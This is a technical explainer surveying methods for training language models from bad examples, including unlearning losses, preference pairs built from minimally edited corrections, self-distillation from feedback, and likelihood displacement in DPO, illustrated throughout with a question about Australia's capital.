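$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_R}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

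A common variant replaces the retain loss with a KL penalty on the retain set's prompts. Neither the retain loss nor the KL penalty was enough to make gradient ascent work in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A retain loss produces little gradient while the model still answers the retained questions well, but the gradient from the gradient-ascent term stays large throughout. Li and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the gradient-ascent term tends to dominate the combined update.

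The retain loss helped NPO a great deal. On forget10, NPO with a retain loss was the only method Zhang and colleagues tried that kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. It still achieved forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55 when forgetting half of the authors, with a retain weight of 5, and 90% of them, with a retain weight of 12.

They also varied the retain weight from 0 to 5 on forget10. Utility rose steadily, as expected, but forget quality also improved until the weight reached about 2, then declined. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, bringing the model closer to the retrained one.

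The retain loss contains no answer to the penalised prompt, so this side effect is not a substitute for a target. Training on "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris." teaches the model to keep answering such questions with a city name. This may keep the model from answering the Australian question with gibberish, but it does not teach the model to prefer "Canberra." to "Melbourne.". Any effect on the Australian question comes indirectly, through shared parameters.

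### Penalising only the offending words

A bad completion usually contains many harmless words, and a penalty on the whole completion lowers their probability as well. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, argue that this is why utility falls under NPO. In their run on forget05, it dropped from 0.76 to 0.11 over ten passes. They had ChatGPT-4 mark the words in each answer that carried the unwanted information, and applied NPO only to those. (Another version used a small language model, which counted a word as harmless if it could guess the word from its context.)

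Penalising only the marked words still reduced utility by 74%. The harmless words also became less probable, although nothing penalised them directly. Zhou and colleagues then added supervised training on the harmless words of the same answers, which they call a preservation loss, and utility declined much more slowly. Unlike a retain loss, this trains the model on the penalised prompt. For "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", it would keep the first five words likely and leave only what follows "is" unspecified. This gives the developer part of a replacement answer without having to write it, but not the part that contains the fact.

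Their last change was to penalise the logit of an unwanted word instead of its log-probability, because penalising the log-probability also raises the logits of other words. In the four-reply calculation, this penalty would lower the logit of "Sydney." and leave the other three unchanged, so the other replies would keep their old proportions. When "Sydney." had fallen to 0.010, "Canberra." would be at 0.104, the same as under the optimal policy with a KL penalty. Shared parameters make this inexact in a real network. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that the logit penalty changed the original model less than NPO on the marked words plus the preservation loss, and gave much higher utility than plain NPO at comparable forget quality.

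### How the methods compare under equal tuning

Inventors of a method often tune it more carefully than its rivals. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) instead gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score is high when the model retains little trace of the forgotten answers. The privacy score uses membership-inference attacks, which try to work out from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The utility score includes the fluency of answers to forgotten questions. The four methods in the table are enough to show the pattern. One of them, RMU, alters the network's internal representations instead of penalising its outputs.

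| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Gradient ascent with a retain loss kept a utility of 0.79 here, so careful tuning can avoid the worst of the collapse. But its forgetting score was 0.97, far above the retrained model's 0.31. It made the forgotten answers much less likely than they would be under a model that had never seen them, and the attacks can exploit that gap. NPO overshot in the same way, but less severely, while SimNPO nearly matched the retrained model.

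The privacy score matters to a developer who must honour a request to delete personal data. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop insulting people doesn't care whether an attacker can tell that the insults were once in its training data. Without the privacy score, the harmonic mean of the forgetting and utility scores is 0.87 for gradient ascent with a retain loss, 0.68 for NPO, 0.53 for RMU and 0.48 for SimNPO, which exactly reverses the order. I don't think this is a case for gradient ascent, since a fifth of the utility is a lot to lose. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings.

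The evidence on SimNPO's utility also conflicts. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift from the original model, and that their utility is far lower than the original's even with a retain loss. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings for both forgetting and utility, which may explain part of the difference in results.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared six methods using Dorna and colleagues' evaluation software. On all three TOFU tasks, NPO and SimNPO achieved much higher forget quality than methods that alter only the prompt. So the NPO family remains a reasonable starting point for a developer with only bad examples, provided they include a retain loss and tune the settings.

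### What the model moves towards instead

NPO doesn't specify replacement answers, but the model still has to answer the forgotten questions. Wang and colleagues used endpoint probing to test whether training consistently moves the model towards particular answers. They ran NPO on forget05 with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 and leaving out the retain loss so that the penalty acted alone. Each run made ten passes over the 200 forgotten question–answer pairs, or 70 steps. The endpoints were the final model's most likely answers to reworded versions of the forgotten questions.

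Wang and colleagues examined checkpoints taken every ten steps, and the probing scores at these checkpoints were positive for both model sizes. They conclude that negative-only training can shape a stable implicit target.

Part of this result is nearly automatic. The penalty was essentially the only thing changing the model, and a final model normally assigns its own answers a higher probability than the starting model did, so the training steps must on balance have raised the probability of those answers. The probing also shows that they did so throughout training, rather than favouring one set of answers first and another later. In the 3-billion-parameter model, however, the angle between the penalty's gradient and the endpoint gradient gradually approached a right angle, and Wang and colleagues say that the effect may not persist in longer training.

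A stable target can still be a bad one. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model is asked which language an invented author usually writes in. Before unlearning with NPO, it gave a full sentence naming English. Afterwards, it replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the new answer was only 0.20, so the automatic measures recorded considerable forgetting even though the fact was intact. A probing score cannot detect this kind of bad endpoint, although this single case was chosen to illustrate the problem and doesn't show how often it happens.

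Li and colleagues attribute such answers to squeezing. Paraphrases of a likely answer are usually likely too, so they tend to gain the probability that the penalty removes from the original wording. A developer who searches the outputs for the exact sentences in the file would miss these paraphrases.

The samples that Zhang and colleagues show from NPO with a retain loss look better by TOFU's standard. The model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences but got the facts wrong. This counts as success on TOFU because the retrained model would also have to guess. A developer trying to correct a false answer would call it a failure, because "Melbourne" is as wrong as "Sydney".

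Li and colleagues address the leaked paraphrases by penalising more of the model's likely outputs. One version of their method also suppresses the model's current most likely tokens at each position. The other samples whole high-confidence answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. On TOFU and two other benchmarks, they report that their method forgets more thoroughly and preserves utility better than earlier methods. Penalising likely answers makes sense when they all reveal the same secret. But for the Australian question, the model's high-confidence answers may include "Canberra", and the method would then penalise the correct answer along with the wrong ones.

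## Write or generate a corrected completion as the target

A developer who knows the right answer can put it in the training data instead of relying on bad examples alone. One way is to revise the undesired completion. Training then raises the probability of the corrected completion and can also lower the probability of the original.

### From a bad reply to a training record

The process starts with a reply the model wrote itself. Suppose a developer asks, "Which city is the capital of Australia, and since when has Parliament met there?" and the model replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, where Parliament has met since 1927." Using the model's own frequent mistakes helps, because penalising a common reply does less damage to good replies than penalising a rare one.

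The developer then writes down the fault, in this case that the city is wrong but the date is right, so that the reviser knows what to change and what to leave alone. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a written protocol for this step in *StageWell*, a set of Chinese emotional-support dialogues. The protocol covers safety failures, five aspects of quality, and whether each reply suits the current stage of the conversation.

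The revision changes one word: "The capital of Australia is Canberra, where Parliament has met since 1927." Before using it, the developer should confirm the answer with a reliable source and check that the rest of the reply is unchanged. The revision also shouldn't rely on information the model won't have when it answers. The resulting record might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Which city is the capital of Australia, and since when has Parliament met there? |
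| Rejected | The capital of Australia is Sydney, where Parliament has met since 1927. |
| Chosen | The capital of Australia is Canberra, where Parliament has met since 1927. |
| Fault | Wrong city; correct date |
| Check | City and date confirmed; no other words changed |

Preference training uses the first three fields, and supervised fine-tuning uses only the prompt and the chosen reply. The last two fields let someone audit the data later.

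Keeping the edit small changes what DPO trains, because its loss depends on the difference between the two replies' log-ratios. The words "The capital of Australia is" appear in both replies after the same text, so their contributions cancel exactly. At the next word, the loss pushes "Canberra" up and "Sydney" down. The final clause does not cancel, because it follows a different city in each reply. The loss makes it more likely after "Canberra" and less likely after "Sydney", which is appropriate here.

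Now suppose the chosen reply were a fresh answer, "Canberra is the capital." The two replies differ from the first word, so DPO would also make the model less likely to open with "The", although nothing is wrong with that opening.

### Where the target can come from

A target does not have to be a human edit, or even a correct answer. The main sources of targets differ in cost and tend to fail in different ways.

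| Source | Main cost | Characteristic fault |
|---|---|---|
| Human edit | Expert time on every example | Small datasets; editors may improve more than the fault |
| Stronger model | Use of that model, plus review | Fluent errors and unrequested changes |
| Same model with a critique | Extra computation and a source of critiques | May misread the critique or lack the knowledge to act on it |
| Fixed "I don't know" | Almost nothing | May spread to questions the model can answer |
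| Plausible alternative answers | A few generated answers per prompt | False by design |

Human revision is expensive, so researchers often reserve it for test data. In *StageWell*, 28 experts revised 120 test dialogues containing 977 question–answer pairs. Plausible alternative answers are suitable targets only when the aim is to make the model forget a fact. They would be a poor way to correct the Australian answer, since "Melbourne" is plausible but wrong.

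### Contrastive revisions with a stronger model

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether revisions make better preference data than separately written answers. Their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), samples an answer from the model under training and has a stronger model improve it with as few changes as possible. The revision is used as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

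They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser or judge. One dataset contained CLAIR revisions. Two others contained pairs of answers in which the judge had picked the better one, with answers from Llama itself in one dataset and from other models in the other. The last paired Llama's answer with a fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo. It serves as a control because its preferred responses come from the same strong model as CLAIR's but are not revisions.

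They measured accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, on which Llama started at 41.45%. The table gives the gain on the benchmark's June 2024 version, in percentage points, at the best of 18 checkpoints. Overlap is the number of distinct tokens the two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Preferred response | Overlap with rejected response | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best loss tried |
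|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revision | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better of two answers from Llama | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better of two answers from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| Fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 |

With DPO, training on the fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers lowered the model's score by 5 points, while training on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions raised it slightly. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the gap to irrelevant differences between the responses, which a contrastive loss reinforces along with the relevant ones.

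But under DPO, training on the revisions improved the model much less than training on choices between two of its own answers. The 7.65-point gain came from an anchored loss, which explicitly raises the preferred response's probability. On the August version of the benchmark, the revisions' lead over the model's own judged answers shrank from 3 points to 0.6, again using each dataset's best loss. The judged answers did better on AlpacaEval, where a model judges responses without known answers. All the gains in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the benchmark itself. Averaged over all checkpoints, though, revisions with the anchored loss still led on both versions of the benchmark.

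The revisions were less useful without the rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone gained at most 2.70 points with revisions and 5.05 with GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers on the August version. This suggests that revisions help mainly through their contrast with the original responses, and that fresh answers may be better targets when the model is only trained to imitate them.

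Even these "minimal" revisions made unnecessary changes. In one published example, Llama wrote that two of five listed restaurants were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number to three but also added a remark about Paris being a culinary capital. Its instructions were to make answers more engaging as well as more correct, so a preference loss would also train Llama to add such remarks.

### Does the edit have to be minimal?

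In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing the minimal-edit instruction. They were training models to conduct practice conversations with autistic children, in which a therapist should not affirm a wrong answer or follow the child off topic. They called both mistakes sycophancy.

They had GPT-4.1 write wrong or evasive replies for the child and had the model respond as the therapist. GPT-4.1 then rewrote sycophantic responses into good ones, keeping whatever was already acceptable, and rewrote good responses into bad ones. In the second case, GPT-4.1 wrote the penalised text, though it stays close to the model's own reply.

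For comparison, Lai and colleagues generated the pairs again without asking for minimal changes. The average similarity within a pair fell from 37% to 22%, and the preferred responses grew from about 16 to 23 Chinese characters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each version with each of eight preference losses. Minimal edits raised the share of non-sycophantic responses under every loss, by 1.1 to 5 percentage points. With DPO, the share rose from 84.1% to 86.8%.

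The consistent improvement is encouraging, but the test set had only 182 conversations, so the gains amount to two to nine responses. GPT-4.1 both wrote the edits and judged the results, which is another limitation. The experiment suggests that small edits help modestly in short replies, where a few characters often determine whether the therapist has affirmed a mistake.

Minimal edits did not prevent repetition. After DPO on the minimally edited pairs, 4.1% of four-token sequences were repeats, up from 1.0%. In one case, when a child said that excavators have wings, the DPO model did not agree but asked "What type of machine is it?" over and over. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone reduced sycophancy less, raising the share of non-sycophantic responses from 58.2% to 68.1%, compared with 86.8% for DPO.

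Lai and colleagues' own loss, TD-DPO, doubles the weight of edited tokens in the rejected response and halves the weight of tokens that both responses share. The Australian example helps explain why it matters which response gets these weights. If both responses have full weight, the pushes on their shared opening cancel. Halving the weight of the shared tokens only in the rejected response leaves half of the preferred response's upward push, while halving it only in the preferred response leaves a downward push on good text.

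| Response with altered weights | Net weight on the shared opening | Non-sycophantic responses | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (DPO) | 0 | 86.8% | 4.13% |
| Both | 0 | 90.1% | 1.41% |
| Rejected only (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 92.3% | 0.33% |
| Preferred only | −0.5 | 80.8% | 5.28% |

The results at +0.5 and −0.5 fit this account, but it can't be the whole explanation. DPO and the version that alters both responses have the same net weight on the opening but different rates of repetition. Words the two responses share after the first edit follow different text, so they do not cancel.

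*StageWell* also tests targeted repairs, but it cannot isolate the benefit of targeting. Wang, Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned four models on rewritten dialogues, then applied DPO to 1,849 pairs in which the preferred response repaired one specified defect. The average score on a five-point quality scale rose from 2.67 to 3.82 after supervised fine-tuning and to 3.99 after DPO, so DPO added only 0.17 of the total gain of 1.32. The researchers did not compare these pairs with less targeted ones, and they used the same protocol to select the defects and score the results.

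### Correct an agent at the step where it erred

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by issuing queries and reading the results over several steps. One mistaken query can lead to errors in every later step. For example, if a question asks for a video game released between 2001 and 2007, the agent might leave the dates out of its query and settle on a newer game. Penalising the whole attempt would also penalise the sensible steps before the mistake.

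*BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places the correction at the mistaken step. A stronger model, the teacher, first writes a brief that lists the original goal, the constraints, the evidence found so far, what is missing, and whether the search has drifted. It uses the brief to judge the agent's next step, without seeing what that step retrieved. If the agent's attempt failed and the teacher finds a specific error with a clearly better alternative, it writes that alternative. The original step and the alternative then form a DPO pair with identical preceding text. If the teacher cannot identify a reliable correction, it creates no pair.

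In a successful attempt, the preferred step is the agent's first correct answer that the evidence supports, and the rejected step is an unnecessary further search. These pairs also teach the agent when to stop searching.

Automatic checks discard pairs that differ only in the agent's reasoning text. They also discard pairs that reveal the brief or other information only the teacher has, because a preferred step that used this information would train the agent to act on something it cannot see.

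Niu and colleagues built 2,424 pairs this way and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| Imitation of the teacher's complete searches | 24.8% |
| BOUND | 29.6% |
| BOUND without the teacher's briefs | 21.2% |
| BOUND with corrections written by the student | 21.7% |
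| BOUND with teacher corrections that ignore the student's error | 24.6% |

Performance fell by nearly 8 points when the student wrote the corrections. The selected steps, briefs and rejected responses stayed the same, so the loss came from the corrections alone. Locating an error precisely was not enough, because the preferred response also had to be good. The corrections also worked better when the teacher was shown the student's actual mistake than when it wrote a generally sensible next step.

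The comparison with imitation changes both the data and the loss, so it does not show how much of the 4.8-point advantage came from correcting individual steps.

### "I don't know" or another answer?

In unlearning, the developer may not want the model to produce the true answer. A fixed "I don't know" is an easy target, and combining it with DPO is called IdkPO. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) proposed using plausible false answers as targets instead.

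AltPO prompts the model to generate alternative answers that change the facts. For a question about where an invented author was born, the alternatives might name other cities. AltPO then trains the model with DPO, using each alternative as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one, and adds a retain loss.

TOFU's standard scores give little weight to what the model writes when asked about forgotten authors, so Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge these answers. It checked whether they were sensible and consistent with the question, so false answers could pass. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-chat trained to forget 10% of the authors.

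| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers to forgotten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| IdkPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO gave far more coherent answers than NPO at a similar level of forgetting, although it sometimes slightly altered the names in a question. The extent of NPO's incoherence is less certain. Its share of sensible answers was 0.52 in the same paper's ablation results, but in a later comparison by Dorna and colleagues it scored close to the maximum on a utility measure that included fluency. Tuning may explain some of this difference, and some may arise because a fluent answer can still contradict the question.

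IdkPO preserved less utility than AltPO on all three TOFU tasks. The largest gap was on forget01, where IdkPO's utility fell from 0.62 to 0.52, even though every answer to a forgotten question counted as sensible. This may be because every penalised prompt shares one preferred response, so the model can lower its loss by making that response more likely regardless of the prompt. Its answers to questions about other authors and general facts would then get worse. The utility score cannot confirm this because it doesn't distinguish unwanted abstentions from wrong answers. Mekala and colleagues also suggest that a generic reply lies far from the model's original answers and so requires larger changes to its weights.

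Training only on the alternative answers, without the penalty, kept 95% of responses sensible, but forget quality fell to about $10^{-12}$ because the model still favoured the original facts. Combining the alternative answers with an unbounded penalty gave a forget quality of 0.14, but only 49% of responses were sensible. In this setting, the model needed both alternative answers to train on and a bounded penalty on the original ones.

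Forget quality also varied with the number of alternatives per question. With only one, it was 0.06, barely above the threshold of 0.05. It rose to 0.74 with five but dropped to 0.25 with ten. More alternatives made the model less confident in its false answers, which gives some protection against misinformation, but developers who deploy such a model should still expect it to invent facts about the forgotten subjects.

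### Use the model's own response to feedback

The model being trained can sometimes correct its own answer after reading an explanation of its mistake. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a model revise its answer after a critique, then trains the model to give answers like the revision on its first attempt. This is self-distillation, in which a model learns to respond to an ordinary prompt as it would to a more informative one.

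Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) describe a method called SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program. The feedback goes into the prompt, along with a successful attempt at the same question if there is one. The model then computes what it would now predict at each position of its original attempt, without writing out a revision.

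Call the feedback $f$. The version of the model that sees $f$ is the self-teacher, and the version that sees only the question is the student. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\operatorname{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\operatorname{stopgrad}$ treats the self-teacher's predictions as fixed, so that the student moves towards the self-teacher and not the reverse. The target at each position is a full distribution over tokens.

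Suppose that, at the position where the model named a city, the student gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60, "Canberra" 0.25 and "Melbourne" 0.15. Given feedback that Sydney was wrong, the self-teacher gives them 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. A gradient step on this loss changes a token's logit in proportion to $p_j(\mathrm{KL} - \log(p_j/q_j))$, where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the student's and self-teacher's probabilities for that token. This quantity is zero when the student matches the self-teacher. Here, the logit of "Sydney" falls by 0.79 units, while "Canberra" rises by 0.57 and "Melbourne" by 0.22. A plain penalty would also raise both alternatives, but only in proportion to their current probabilities.

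The drawback is that, under the same formula, the student would learn "Melbourne" if the self-teacher misread the feedback and gave that answer 0.75. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) notes that the correction is useful only if the model's reading of the feedback provides informative support for the right tokens.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the feedback included runtime errors and failed tests. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Each training step took only slightly longer, because re-scoring an existing attempt takes much less compute than generating a new one.

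They also tried tasks that returned only a score, where SDPO used a successful attempt from the same batch as feedback for the failed ones. They trained two models on four science subjects and a tool-use task. After five hours of training, SDPO had reached a higher peak accuracy than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons. GRPO did better on biology with both models and on tool use with one. About 70% of SDPO's total advantage came from chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where it scored 80.0% against 56.7%. The average therefore overstates the improvement a developer should expect on a new task.

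Training was more stable when the self-teacher changed slowly, as a running average of recent students or a blend with the initial model. Hübotter and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with a symmetric measure to improve stability. Larger models gained more from SDPO, which fits the idea that they use feedback better.

The form of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a critique of each step in the model's attempt with a complete reference solution. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the critique. A reference solution solves the problem differently, so it shifts the self-teacher's predictions even at correct steps, whereas the critique shifts them mainly where the reasoning fails. This is the token-level counterpart of the contrast between CLAIR's revisions and GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers.

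Other results are less favourable. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to GPU code and scored 26.3% with execution feedback, against 30.4% without it. The three runs with feedback ranged from about 19% to 36%, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there was no sign that the feedback helped. The paper suggests that feedback may be redundant when the task provides detailed numerical rewards.

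### When a corrected target doesn't help

Sometimes a developer knows that a reply is wrong but not what would be right, and an error message can leave the model in the same position. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that when successes were rare, raw feedback was not enough for effective self-distillation, because it often reported a failure without identifying the decision that caused it. The paper's remedy is to have the teacher explain the failure first. For a factual question, the reviser could still abstain from answering but remove only the unsupported claim, keeping the part the model got right: "I'm not sure which city is the capital, but Parliament has met there since 1927."

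A wrong revision can be worse than none, because training would reinforce "Melbourne" just as it would "Canberra" if a reviser marked it as correct. Lai and colleagues had an expert in autism intervention check 1,200 generated pairs, and the expert rejected 106 (about 9%). Their pairs concerned a narrow task with detailed instructions, so the error rate could be higher elsewhere.

Some replies also contain little worth keeping. In Lai and colleagues' data, corrected replies were 47% similar to the originals when the error was factual, but only 26% similar when the therapist had followed the child off topic. If nearly the whole reply has to change, one alternative is to sample several new replies from the model and pick the best. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' June comparison, DPO worked better with judged pairs of the model's own answers than with any other dataset. Sampling works only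 if the model sometimes gives a good answer.

Finally, training on generic targets can teach a model to respond generically. Reward models that score a whole response with one number can have this effect even when nobody has chosen a stock reply. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues compared such a model with one trained to rewrite rejected responses into preferred ones. They rewarded the tokens that the rewriting model would have kept and penalised those it would have changed.

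On safety dialogues with Llama2-7B, the single-number reward led to stock refusals. Usefulness, as scored by a separate model, fell from −2.65 to −12.23, but with rewards from the rewriting model it fell only to −4.03. GPT-4 also compared the safety of each trained model's responses with the starting model's. The win rate was 0.81 with the rewriting model's rewards and 0.60 with the single-number reward. The rewriting model was trained on the same preference pairs, so the additional information came from how the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones.

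## Train on pairs without lowering the preferred response

A corrected completion works as a substitute target only if training makes it more likely, and pairing it with the undesired completion does not guarantee this. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two completions' log-ratios, so it can fall while both completions become less likely.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 10% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. The table shows two possible results of training on that pair.

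| Reply | Before training | Preferred reply raised | Preferred reply displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "Sydney." | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All other replies | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

In both cases "Canberra." becomes 20 times as likely relative to "Sydney.", so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554. But in the last column, the model gives some other answer 94% of the time. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They point out that DPO's weight on a pair approaches zero as the gap between the two responses widens, whatever their absolute probabilities, so almost nothing in the loss raises the probability of "Canberra." again.

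### How the preferred response loses probability

If the logits were independent, a DPO step on a pair of one-token replies would always make the preferred reply more likely. In a real network, the logits at each position all depend on the same hidden vector, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. A token's logit is the inner product of this hidden vector and the token's own output vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector towards the preferred token's output vector and away from the rejected token's, which also changes the logits of all the other tokens.

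A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the output vectors are 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", so that "Never" is a stronger version of "No", and that training changes only the hidden vector. A training step that prefers "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden vector by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. This changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −0.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. If their probabilities started at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, they are now 0.54, 0.21 and 0.25. After four such steps, the probability of "Yes" is 0.88, although the DPO loss has fallen at every step.

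Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

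| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
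| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

The fourth row has the largest fall but is harmless, because the tokens that gained probability differ from "Yes" only in capitalisation or a leading space. The damage came when the two answers meant nearly the same thing. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to training on many examples or long responses, or to the initial supervised fine-tuning. Displacement still occurred with one prompt and one token per response, which rules out most of these explanations, and Razin and colleagues got similar results from models without the initial fine-tuning.

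### Measuring similarity with hidden vectors

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Write $H^+$ for the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ for the same sum over the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

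The first term reflects how much training against the rejected response also lowers the preferred response's likelihood, and the second reflects how much training on the preferred response raises it. A higher score therefore predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely trainable parameters, considers only the change at one instant, and replaces a set of coefficients, which were mostly positive in practice, with 1.

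The score has a length bias. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors of different responses to the same prompt were positive, so a long rejected response raises the score simply by adding terms. A length-normalised version replaces the sums with averages. If the two average vectors have equal norms, this version has a maximum of zero, which it reaches when the vectors are identical.

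Razin and colleagues tested the original score on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with AI-rated responses. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. The groups had the same order by CHES as by displacement. The preferred responses became much less likely in the high-scoring groups and more likely in the low-scoring ones.

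Ranking pairs by edit distance did not work as a substitute for the score, because the preferred responses became more likely in almost every group. A small correction, such as "Canberra" for "Sydney", therefore doesn't automatically cause displacement. A developer should compute the score with the model they intend to train, which takes one pass over the data and no training.

### When training to refuse lowers the refusal rate

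The "No" and "Never" problem also appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two responses from each model. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response, and if both had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The researchers ran DPO on 85% of the resulting pairs and kept the rest for testing.

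On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on the test prompts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drops. The trained models complied with some prompts that had initially drawn two refusals.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices were not the cause.

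Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rate fell again when they kept more. Training on the full dataset with an added supervised term on the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models did not cause displacement either.

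A developer can often find such pairs without computing anything, by labelling each response as a refusal or an answer and looking for pairs where both responses have the same label. But the experiment doesn't justify discarding 95% of every preference dataset. All the prompts were unsafe, so we can't tell from the refusal rate whether the filtered model also rejects harmless requests. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following, where they think displacement may often be benign.

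Two papers question filtering out difficult or similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports better results from keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs still carry useful information. Its method uses them only as comparisons, without a loss designed to widen the gap between the two responses.

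### What each repair adds to the loss

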